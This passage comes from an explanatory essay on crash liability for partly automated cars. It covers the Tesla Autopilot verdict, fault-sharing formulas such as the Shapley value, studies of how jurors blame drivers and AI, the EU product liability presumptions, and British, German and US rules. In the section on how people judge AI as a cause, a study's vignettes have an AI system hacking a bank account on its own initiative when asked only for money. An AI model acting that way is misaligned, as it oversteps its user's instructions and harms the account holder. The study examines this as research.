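The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, which Hanson Bridgett breaks down as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most cases in 2006, so Tesla owes only its 33% share of each sum. That comes to $19.5 million and $23.1 million, the figures in Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

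| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

McGee will not pay his share of the award, Reuters (2025) reported, and nobody else will pay it under this judgment. For that share, the victims have only whatever he paid them in his settlement. The punitive damages were in addition to Tesla's share.

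Under joint and several liability, the victims could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla, instead of the $42.6 million it now owes them in compensation. But McGee settled, and some states with joint liability subtract the amount that the settling person paid, which would have left Tesla owing most of the $129 million if McGee paid little. Others subtract the settling person's percentage of responsibility, which would have left Tesla owing the same $42.6 million. In those states, the victims would have gained from joint liability only if they had kept McGee in the case.

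Because Florida uses several liability, each percentage point of fault that the jury shifted from McGee to Tesla was worth $1.29 million to the victims. A 50-50 split would have given them another $22 million.

The same design, crash and percentages of fault can cost a manufacturer tens of millions of dollars or nothing, depending on who was hurt. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so the court made no deduction for their own fault. A driver who sues the manufacturer is in a much weaker position. If McGee had been the injured person and the jury had chosen the same percentages, he would have collected nothing in most states, as Marquette Law School points out. Florida would have let him recover 33% of his damages for a crash in 2019, but in 2023 it adopted a rule that bars recovery by people who are more than 50% at fault.

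Tesla also disputes the amount of damages. In its August 2025 motion, Tesla said the jury gave Angulo $70 million when the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million, and that comparable Florida cases supported no more than $15 million. It asked the court to cut the total to $69 million, which would reduce Tesla's share to about $23 million.

### How jurors choose the percentages

The judge asks jurors to divide responsibility into percentages that add up to 100 but gives them no formula for doing so. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, suggests that they consider how dangerous each person's conduct was, what that person knew about the danger, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. It does not say how to weigh these factors against one another.

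In Benavides, causation alone does not explain why the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla rather than half to each, because on the plaintiffs' account the crash would not have happened without both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design. The jurors may have thought McGee's conduct was worse than Tesla's. They may also have compromised, or given Tesla a smaller share because they were not certain that its design had made the difference. The law does not allow jurors to reduce a share because of such doubt, since a cause that is more likely than not counts as fully proved, but the percentages do not show whether they did so.

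### Degree of responsibility and the Shapley value

Computer scientists and economists have proposed several ways to calculate a contributor's share. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised one called the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of other things that would have to change before the contributor became a but-for cause.

In the earlier example of two cars that hit the same pedestrian, neither car is a but-for cause, though either would have been one if the other had stopped. For each car *n* is 1, so its degree of responsibility is one half, which is more sensible than zero. But the measure does not divide responsibility when both causes are necessary. On the plaintiffs' account of Benavides, McGee and Tesla each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

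The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley invented to divide the gains from cooperation, always produces shares that add up to the total. To calculate it, an analyst adds the contributors one at a time and records how much the harm rises with each addition. A contributor's share is the average increase when it is added, taken over every possible order.

Suppose a car's brakes fail to engage while the driver is not watching the road. Either working brakes or an attentive driver would have prevented the crash. The harm from the crash is 40, or 100 if a barrier that should have been beside the road is missing. The missing barrier does no harm if there is no crash.

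The but-for test divides responsibility poorly. If either the braking failure or the driver's inattention had been absent, there would have been no harm, so the test attributes the full 100 to each. With the barrier in place the harm would have been 40, so the test attributes 60 to its absence. These figures add up to 260 because the test counts the same harm more than once. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging the harm each cause adds over the six possible orders of the three causes.

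| Order of arrival | Braking failure adds | Inattention adds | Missing barrier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, driver, barrier | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Brakes, barrier, driver | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Driver, brakes, barrier | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Driver, barrier, brakes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier, brakes, driver | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Barrier, driver, brakes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The shares are 40, 40 and 20, and a shorter calculation shows why. The first 40 units of harm needed only the brakes and the driver, so those two take 20 each. The other 60 needed all three contributors, so each of the three takes 20. A court does something similar when it separates injuries and divides each one among those who caused it, except that the formula always divides equally.

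### Shares when the outcome is uncertain

In the barrier example, working brakes would certainly have prevented the crash. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to cases where a better action would only have made the harm less likely. In its example, two automated cars approach a junction in snow and collide because neither brakes. Braking would have left the first car with a 20% chance of sliding into the junction anyway, and the second car with a 60% chance.

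If both cars had braked, the chance of a collision would have been 20% of 60%, or 12%. The cars' choices therefore raised the risk from 12% to 100%, and Mu and Najib divide only those 88 percentage points between the cars. The first car gets 64 and the second 24, because the first was better able to stop and its decision not to brake made more difference. The remaining 12 points are due to the snow.

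Leaving some of the risk unassigned is sensible, since nobody at the junction could have removed it. But the calculation takes each car's ability to stop as given. If the second car slid more easily because its owner had neglected the tyres, the calculation would assign that car a smaller share of the responsibility, whereas a court would probably count the neglect against the owner.

### Shares for the parts of a car

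A manufacturer that has paid damages may want to recover some of the money from the suppliers of the parts that failed. *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, by Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, proposes a calculation that the companies could write into their contracts. It compares each part's behavior with its agreed specification and finds the smallest sets of parts that would have prevented the failure if they had worked as specified. It then measures how much correcting each part matters within those sets, averages the results and scales them into shares that add up to one.

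They illustrate this with a simplified emergency braking system that applies a force of 420 units, when the car's hardware can tolerate only forces below 250. The speedometer, the radar and one of the braking settings all give values that are too high, and a fourth part, which calculates the final force, adds a small error. Correcting any single part still leaves the force above 250, but correcting any two of the first three brings it down to 220. The speedometer and radar each receive 35% of the liability, and the braking setting receives 30% because its error is smaller. The fourth part receives none, although it was faulty, because correcting it would not have helped to prevent the failure.

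Aryan and colleagues compared their method with the Shapley value on randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 parts, with 1,000 systems of each size. The two usually gave identical shares of responsibility. When the method considered sets of up to three parts, the shares differed substantially in at most about 7% of the systems of any size. The method is also much faster, because the work of calculating Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of parts.

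The method suits disputes between companies better than a case like Benavides. It assigns no liability to a part that meets its specification, and Aryan and colleagues leave flaws in the manufacturer's own design for future work. The manufacturing-defect claim in Benavides had been dismissed, so the jury was considering only Tesla's design, and the method would have identified no faulty part.

### Limiting what others can do

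In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues measure how much one road user limits another's choices. They count the ways a person could speed up, slow down or turn over a short period without a collision, given what the other road user actually did. They then count the safe options the person would have had if the other road user had made the normally expected move, such as continuing at the same speed in the same direction. The score is the fraction of those options that the actual move took away.

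Suppose a pedestrian would have had 50 units of safe options if a delivery robot had gone straight on, but has only 20 after the robot cuts across. The robot removed 30 of the 50 units, so its score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the pedestrian had no way to avoid a collision, and a negative score means the robot gave the pedestrian more room than expected. Engineers can calculate the score even if no crash follows, so a car could use it when planning a manoeuvre.

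The score depends heavily on which move counts as normal. Continuing at a constant speed is a poor standard for a car approaching a stop sign. George and colleagues allow other standards, including rules of safe driving, but choosing one then involves much of the judgment about fault. The measure also treats each vehicle as a single moving point, so it could show how little chance McGee's car gave the people beside the Tahoe, but not how much of that was due to McGee and how much to Autopilot.

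### What the formulas leave out

No court has to follow these numbers. In an American trial, the jury decides the percentages, and jurors must weigh fault as well as causation. A formula based on causation alone omits several factors they consider.

The Shapley value does not account for duty. If Benavides Leon and Angulo had been somewhere else that evening, the car would not have hurt them, so their presence was also a but-for cause. A Shapley calculation that included their presence, McGee's inattention and Tesla's design would assign a third of the responsibility to each. No court would reduce the victims' compensation for standing beside a parked car, because they had done nothing wrong. Someone therefore has to make a legal judgment about which contributors are blameless and exclude them before the calculation.

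The formulas also leave out foreseeability and the seriousness of the wrong. In the barrier example, the driver's 40 would be the same whether he was watching a film, glanced at a road sign or fainted. The road authority's 20 would be the same whether the barrier had been missing for an hour or a year.

The shares also depend on how the contributors are counted. If the braking failure in the example required both a faulty sensor and a software error, the calculation would have four contributors instead of three. The sensor, the software and the driver would each receive 28.3, and the missing barrier would receive 15. The driver's share would fall from 40 to 28.3, even though he had done the same thing. The manufacturer would therefore have a reason to describe the car as one contributor, and the driver's lawyer would have a reason to describe it as several.

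Finally, the formulas require the harm that each combination of contributors would have caused, which is a counterfactual. The parties in Benavides could not agree on what McGee would have done without Autopilot, and averaging disputed figures cannot settle that. The formulas are still useful for exposing double counting and showing which disagreements would change the result.

### How people blame drivers

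Since jurors have no formula, the percentages depend on how people ordinarily assign blame. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied this for cars that need a supervising driver in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each person read one of five stories. In all of them, the car had been driving itself well for a long time, met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over at once, but the driver failed to do so. In one story the driver had been watching the road. In the other four the driver had been distracted, briefly or for longer, either by choosing to use the car's screen or by mind-wandering.

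Participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer on separate scales from 0 to 100. The manufacturer's rating was about 56 points below the driver's, and the car's was about 65 points below. They understood that distraction made a driver less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they did not blame the driver less for it. Distraction raised the driver's rating by about 10 points, with a wide margin of error. Whether the driver had chosen the distraction made no clear difference.

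Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because long periods of supervision are known to make people less attentive. Many participants reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise and had failed, which is close to Tesla's argument about McGee. But the researchers did not tell participants how automation affects attention, and 201 of the 250 people recruited never or rarely drove such cars. The Benavides jurors heard experts explain those effects and still gave the driver two-thirds of the responsibility, though they gave the manufacturer much more than the study's results would lead one to expect.

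Other driving experiments have had conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed an automated co-driver less than a human one when both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more. The wording of a story and the role it gives the human seem to affect blame a great deal.

### How people judge AI as a cause

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) examines what makes an AI system seem like a cause. It reports five online studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read stories in which a person gives an AI system an instruction and somebody's bank account is hacked. They rated how much each party had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

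When the person asked only for money and the system chose to hack, participants rated the system as the stronger cause, at 80 against 42 for the person. When the person ordered the hacking, participants rated the person higher, at 82 against 62 for the system. When a machine ordered the hacking and a human carried it out, participants still rated the human as the stronger cause.

When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, participants rated the developer as a strong cause. The user's ratings fell, while the system's hardly changed. In another study, they described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing as before. Participants in this study were not dividing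 a fixed total, so they could have raised one rating without lowering another. The Shapley value has the same weakness, because listing one contributor as two can change the shares of the others.

These figures do not transfer to car crashes, because hacking a bank, unlike missing a stop sign, is a deliberate crime. The finding about extra parties is more likely to transfer, and it suggests that a plaintiff would benefit from describing in detail the people and decisions behind a driving system.

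### Where blame for the machine goes

A driving system cannot be a defendant, so a juror who blames the system has to give its share to someone else. A November 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues examined how people reassign that share. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories involving generative AI, about a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

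About 36% of participants blamed the system itself in at least one story. When they had to reassign its share of the blame, they gave some of it to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the company, in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system (73%). One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. Without the system, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell.

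The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the company should take on its system's entire share of responsibility. If people had scaled up the other three shares in proportion, the victim and user would also have received more blame. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), which is a better estimate of how often people moved blame in a way that needs explaining.

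In a car case the shift might be smaller, because product liability law holds the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. The participants also read short stories, heard no lawyers or experts and did not deliberate with other jurors. Still, if jurors in a case like Benavides moved ten percentage points of fault from the maker to the driver, the victims would lose $12.9 million under several liability.

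In the final stage, the researchers taught participants the liability rules, and a calculator showed them what their percentages meant in money. Some learned a rule with a cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is 50% at fault. Participants changed their answers enough to cross the cut-off in only 10 of 258 judgments under those rules, and in 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only rules without cut-offs. Across the four rules combined, answers shifted slightly in the victims' favour, by 3.9 percentage points, but no single rule had a clear effect. Those who crossed the cut-off usually gave a new reason based on the facts, or no reason, and did not mention the money. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, while repeating nearly the same explanation.

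In a study cited by Nguyen and colleagues, Eli Best and John Donohue analyzed real verdicts and found that juries in states with a 51% cut-off assigned victims more than 50% of the responsibility less often than juries in states without one. Jurors may be adjusting their findings to avoid leaving victims with nothing, though the states may also differ in which cases reach trial.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had moved the system's blame to a user with no money. The proposal would not help in the 23 judgments where the blame moved only to the victim, because joint liability does not restore what a court deducts for the victim's own fault.

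## Legal rules that ease or shift the burden of proof

A jury can assign a carmaker a share of responsibility only after the victim proves that a defect in the car was a cause of the harm. Sometimes nobody has the evidence needed, or only the maker does. Some legal rules make proof easier, for example by having courts presume the causal link unless the maker disproves it. Others let the victim collect from an insurer or the vehicle's owner without proving anything about the software.

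A hypothetical crash helps to compare these rules. A driver using a Level 2 system looks at her phone on a town street. A man is standing in the lane behind his broken-down van, and the car hits him at 40 mph without braking. Tests show that the same car model usually brakes for pedestrians in such conditions, and an engineer calculates that braking would have stopped the car in time. But the software kept no log of what it detected or decided, so nobody can tell why the car did not brake. The pedestrian did nothing wrong and can easily prove that the driver was careless. His case against the maker is harder to prove, because the maker will argue that glare or the van's shape made the sensors fail in a way that no reasonable design could have prevented.

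### Disclosure and the presumption of defect

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and a maker is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove.

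If the pedestrian presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose its relevant evidence. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to the recitals (the directive's explanatory notes) in the version published by the Council of the EU, the maker may have to compile new documents from what it holds. That would have helped the Benavides plaintiffs with the logs they could not search. The disclosure rule does not cover records held by third parties, so national law would decide whether the pedestrian could get the driver's phone records from her phone company.

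Under the directive, the court presumes that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. The failure need not be deliberate, whereas Judge Bloom would not treat the defect in McGee's car as proved unless Tesla had acted in bad faith. Tesla's negligent failure to produce the snapshot would probably have raised the presumption under the directive, though Tesla could still have tried to disprove the defect.

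However, the car in the example kept no log, so its maker has none to disclose. Under the recitals, a court should presume a defect if the product lacks logging equipment that EU or national law requires. A Level 3 car without the records that UN Regulation 157 requires would fall under this rule. If no law requires a Level 2 car to record why its software did not brake, the pedestrian cannot use the rule.

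A court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A car that swerves into a wall on an empty road might qualify, but a failure to brake is less obviously a malfunction because no automatic braking system responds to every hazard.

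The pedestrian may be able to prove the defect without a presumption. A court must consider all the circumstances when assessing a defect, including whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. Preventing damage is the only purpose of automatic emergency braking. If the court treats the braking software as a separate product, its failure to brake, together with the tests of the same model, would be strong evidence of a defect.

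### The presumptions of causation

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Under the recitals, the court should judge this mainly from similar cases. A collision is the typical result of brakes that do not engage, so the pedestrian would not have to prove that working brakes would have saved him. The directive does not settle whether a defect the court has only presumed counts as "established". If so, a maker that withholds its records could face a presumption of defect and then a presumption of causation.

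This rule could matter even more for the claims about driver behaviour in Benavides, where the evidence was weakest. A crash by an inattentive driver is arguably the typical result of poor driver monitoring. A court that accepted this would presume that better monitoring would have prevented the crash, and the maker would have to show that the driver would have looked away anyway. The maker could reply that inattentive drivers crash in every kind of car, so such a crash is not typical of a monitoring defect. Courts will have to decide how specifically the damage must match the defect.

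The directive has a further rule for claimants who cannot establish the defect or the link even after disclosure. The court must presume either or both if two conditions hold:

- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The claimant shows that the defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The claimant has to argue, but not prove, that the difficulties are excessive. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. A claimant does not have to explain what makes the AI system hard to understand, because requiring that would defeat the purpose of the rule. The pedestrian could satisfy the first condition by pointing out that the decision not to brake came from software that left no record. He could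 offer the engineer's calculation and the tests for the second.

The directive does not define "likely", and the word's effect depends on the country. According to the recitals, the ordinary standard of proof "often calls for a high degree of probability". German judges ordinarily have to be practically certain of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely makes a German claimant's task much easier. Irish courts already ask only whether a fact is more likely than not, so the rule adds little in Ireland if "likely" means a probability above one half.

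The first condition may also vary, because Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of national laws, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive generally forbids member states from being either more or less generous than its text, so courts may have to decide whether the proposed wording is lawful.

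### How a maker rebuts a presumption

A maker can argue that the conditions for a presumption are not met, or it can disprove the presumed fact. On the conditions, it might argue that the case is not excessively difficult to prove because it has handed over a complete log that an ordinary expert can read. To disprove the causal link, it could show that no braking would have stopped the car in the distance available. On the figures used earlier for Card Sound Road, a car that could respond only once the software marked the Tahoe would have hit it however quickly the brakes came on. That would rebut the claim that braking would have prevented the collision, but not the claim that it would have made the injuries less severe.

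The maker in the example would struggle to rebut the presumption. Its best evidence would be a replay of the original software on the recorded scene, but no recording exists. If it staged a similar scene on a track and the system braked, the pedestrian would argue that a system that brakes on the track but not in the street is unreliable. The presumption thus shifts the disadvantage of the missing log from the pedestrian, who would bear it under ordinary rules of proof, to the maker. The directive leaves national courts to decide how strong the maker's evidence must be.

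The directive also lists defences that the maker has to prove. A maker escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the product was under its control, although a country may remove this defence, and Finland will. A maker can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the car went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from software the maker still controls, including an update it sent or a safety update it failed to send.

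### When someone else contributed

Under Article 13 of the directive, a maker's liability is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The pedestrian can therefore collect full compensation from the maker even if the driver was careless, and the maker can then seek a contribution from the driver if national law allows it. In Benavides, this rule would have made Tesla liable for all $129 million of the compensatory damages instead of $42.6 million.

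The rule applies only if the defect was a cause of the crash. A maker can still argue, as Tesla did, that the driver alone caused the crash and would have done so in a car without the defect. If the injured person was careless, the court may reduce the award or refuse one. A driver in McGee's position who sued over his own injuries might therefore recover nothing.

Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the whole amount from any of them. The maker of the finished car is also liable for defective parts it installed, so a claimant who can show that the car as a whole was defective does not have to work out which supplier's part failed. That question could have arisen from Mary Cummings's evidence if separate companies had supplied the brakes and the driving software.

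### Which states have enacted it

A directive requires states to change their own laws. Until a state does so, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company there, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. All 27 member states must make the changes by 9 December 2026.

Many member states will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post for small Austrian software businesses. The post also reports that Austria still had no government bill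 before parliament on 4 December. Some other states with drafts may also have finished during the autumn.

The law firm CMS notes in *Transposition Time* that Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which the claimant has to prove the defect and the causal link without the directive's presumptions.

Even in states that meet the deadline, most crashes in the next few years will involve cars sold under the old rules. Under the recitals, however, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as making it available again on the date of the update, so a claimant could argue that the new rules cover a 2024 car that received a new driving system in 2027. An update that only fixes a fault would probably not count, because a modification is substantial only if it changes the product in certain ways,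 such as creating a new hazard.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers claims over defective products, mostly against the companies that make or supply them. In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault, including those against people and companies that use AI systems. In an earlier draft of the product rules, the Council of the EU described this proposal as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for these claims.

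Suppose a robotaxi company skips a required safety check, and one of its cars then fails to brake for a pedestrian. The pedestrian can prove that the company was careless and that the failure to brake injured him, but he may be unable to prove that the skipped check caused the software to fail. The proposal would have had the court presume that link if it was reasonably likely. The pedestrian would still have needed a braking calculation to prove that the failure to brake caused his injury. For AI systems that EU law treats as high-risk, an injured person could also have asked a court to order the disclosure of evidence before suing.

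The proposal would have helped claimants less against an ordinary motorist, because its presumption applied to a private user only in limited circumstances, such as when the user had materially interfered with how the system operated. The driver in the example had not interfered, and the pedestrian can prove the driver's carelessness in the usual way.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was enough. The AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI systems but does not give an injured person a right to compensation, so it does not fill this gap.

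### Insurers that pay first in Great Britain

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer has to compensate the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself. This applies even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident. The victim does not have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anybody was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for deciding which vehicles qualify. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching it, and a company has to take responsibility for how it drives. As of 2025, the government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

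These Acts do not help the pedestrian in the example, because a Level 2 car is not driving itself in the legal sense. He does not need them, because British drivers must have insurance for injuries to other people, and the driver's insurer would pay him in full for her negligence. He would not have to mention the brakes. Her insurer might sue the maker for a contribution, but it would have to prove the defect and the causal link.

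If the car had been an authorised self-driving vehicle, its insurer would pay the pedestrian. The person in the driver's seat would have done nothing wrong by looking at a phone, and could also claim for her own injuries. The insurer would take over the dispute about the missing log. It is better placed than an individual to pursue the maker, because it handles many claims and may notice that the same model keeps failing in the same way.

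The scheme works less well when the parties dispute who or what was at fault. Parliament did not define when a vehicle "causes" an accident. If a pedestrian steps out too late for any driver to stop, the insurer can argue that the vehicle was present but did not cause the accident. It remains unclear whether the victim must show that the vehicle drove worse than a careful person would have. Pattinson and colleagues' concern about access to data applies when an insurer contests this point. An insurer can also argue that a person had taken back control before the crash, and the English presumption about computers supports the car's log as evidence.

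The Acts also limit what some victims can recover. The court reduces the award if the victim was partly to blame. The person in charge of the car cannot claim if the accident happened entirely because she let it start driving itself when that was not appropriate. An insurance policy can exclude the policyholder's own injuries if they resulted from software changes that the policy prohibits, or from not installing updates that the policyholder knew, or should have known, were critical to safety.

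### Germany's liability of the vehicle's keeper

Germany has an older and broader rule. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle is liable if the vehicle's operation kills or injures someone, even if nobody was careless. The keeper is the person who has the use of the vehicle and bears its running costs, usually the owner. The only general defence is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event from outside that nobody could have prevented, so a fault in the car's own software does not qualify. The keeper must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

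The pedestrian therefore wins by proving that the car hit him. He does not need the log, an expert or evidence that the driver was looking at her phone. The driver is also liable unless she proves she was not at fault, and here she clearly was at fault. The rule applies at every SAE level, so the victim can collect without a German court first deciding whether the driver or the system was driving.

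The keeper is liable for at most €5 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, or €10 million if the use of an automated driving function caused the damage. To recover more, a victim has to prove that someone was at fault or that the car was defective. The pedestrian could do so by proving the driver's negligence, which carries unlimited liability. Victims of a driverless robotaxi would have to rely on product liability for the excess, where the new EU presumptions would help them.

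German keeper liability excludes anyone who was engaged in operating the vehicle when it injured them, so a driver whose automatic brakes failed has to sue the maker. It has also excluded vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, which left out most electric scooters. Hausding (2026) reports in *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* that in July 2026 the German parliament scheduled a vote on extending keeper liability to these scooters, to make claims easier for victims.

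Compulsory insurance explains much of the difference between these outcomes and Benavides. In 2019 Florida did not require most drivers to insure against injuring other people. If a bystander is badly injured there, the carmaker may be the only defendant able to pay, so proof of the car's contribution can decide whether the bystander is compensated. In Britain and Germany, that proof more often decides whether the driver's insurer can recover the money from the carmaker.

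### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

American courts have long let juries infer a defect from the way a product failed. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a plaintiff need not identify a specific defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not caused solely by something else. Florida adopted a similar rule in Cassisi v. Maytag (1981), which concerned a fire that the plaintiffs traced to a clothes dryer. The fire had destroyed the evidence of what went wrong inside the dryer.

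The word "solely" helps the pedestrian because the driver's inattention, though one cause of the collision, does not explain why the brakes did not engage. The pedestrian could probably get his claim to a jury by showing that the same model normally brakes for pedestrians in those conditions. A 2013 case against Toyota over the sudden acceleration of a Camry supports this. The plaintiff could not identify the software fault or any physical trace of it, but a federal judge in California, applying Georgia law, let the claim go to trial on evidence of how the car had behaved.

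An inference is weaker than the EU's presumptions. Jurors may infer a defect, but they may also find for the maker even if it offers no evidence. Under the directive, a court that presumes a defect must treat it as proved until the maker disproves it. Even if a Florida jury found for the pedestrian, the maker would owe only its own share of the damages.

The malfunction rule would have helped the plaintiffs little with most of the Benavides case. Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road and the steering-wheel sensor measured force as Tesla had designed them to, so neither was a malfunction. The failure to brake for the Tahoe fits the rule better, although Tesla said this was also by design.

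### Shifting the burden among several defendants

In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters fired their shotguns towards the plaintiff at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from, so each hunter had a one-half chance of having fired it, and the plaintiff would have lost against both under the ordinary rule. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable.

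The case doesn't help the pedestrian, although it seems to fit a crash with two suspects. Both hunters had been careless towards the victim, and the only question was which of them had hit him. In the example, the driver was certainly a cause, and nobody has yet proved that the maker did anything wrong. A court cannot shift the burden to a defendant merely on the plaintiff's suspicion.

The doctrine also fits poorly when either the sensor supplier or the software supplier made the part that failed, because probably only one of them supplied a defective part, whereas both hunters had fired carelessly. New Jersey's Supreme Court went further in Anderson v. Somberg (1975), after the tip of a surgical instrument broke off in a patient's spine. The surgeon, the hospital, the distributor and the manufacturer all had to prove that they were not to blame, and the jury had to find at least one of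 them liable. That rule would suit a passenger hurt in a driverless car, who was as helpless as the patient, but few courts have followed it.

American courts are more willing to shift the burden when a defect has made an injury worse. Under the Restatement, a maker whose defective product increased the harm is liable only for the increase if the evidence shows how large it was. If the evidence does not show this, the maker is liable for all of the harm. Not every state accepts this rule. Where it applies, a pedestrian like the woman the Cruise robotaxi dragged would not lose her case just because doctors could not tell which injuries came from the dragging. She would still have to prove that a defect caused the dragging and that the dragging made her injuries worse.

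### American legislation

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A carmaker could not, for example, escape liability by claiming that a trained network decided on its own not to brake. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, such as the driver. An injured pedestrian would still have to prove the defect and the causal link.

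Some states have rules specific to automated driving. Michigan requires manufacturers that run certain fleets of automated vehicles to assume liability for incidents in which the driving system is at fault. This settles who pays, but someone still has to show that the system was at fault. Florida protects the original manufacturer from liability when another company converts its car into an autonomous vehicle, unless the defect was already in the car. The victim of a crash involving a converted car therefore has to prove which company's work was defective, whereas the EU rule lets the victim treat the product as a whole.

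One bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and another would narrow it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue developers under federal product liability law for harm from defective design or inadequate warnings, but plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish specified information about those systems. It would not protect a carmaker from a claim like the pedestrian's, because an ordinary driver is not using the system to give professional advice.

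A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using them. The victim would still have to show that the model caused the injury.

The table applies each rule to the example. It also gives the result for the driver if she had been the one injured.

| Rule | Pedestrian | Driver, if injured |
|---|---|---|
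| EU directive | Probably wins the full amount from the maker | The court may reduce her award or refuse one because of her own fault |
| British Acts of 2018 and 2024 | Do not apply to a Level 2 car, but her ordinary insurer pays him | Do not apply, so she has to sue the maker |
| German keeper liability | Wins from the keeper's insurer, up to the ceiling | No claim, because she was driving |
| American malfunction inference | Probably reaches a jury, but in Florida recovers only the maker's share | May reach a jury, but in Florida recovers nothing if she was more than 50% at fault |
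| Summers v. Tice | No help | No help |
| California's AB 316 | No help with proof | No help with proof |

### Paying for harm the maker did not cause

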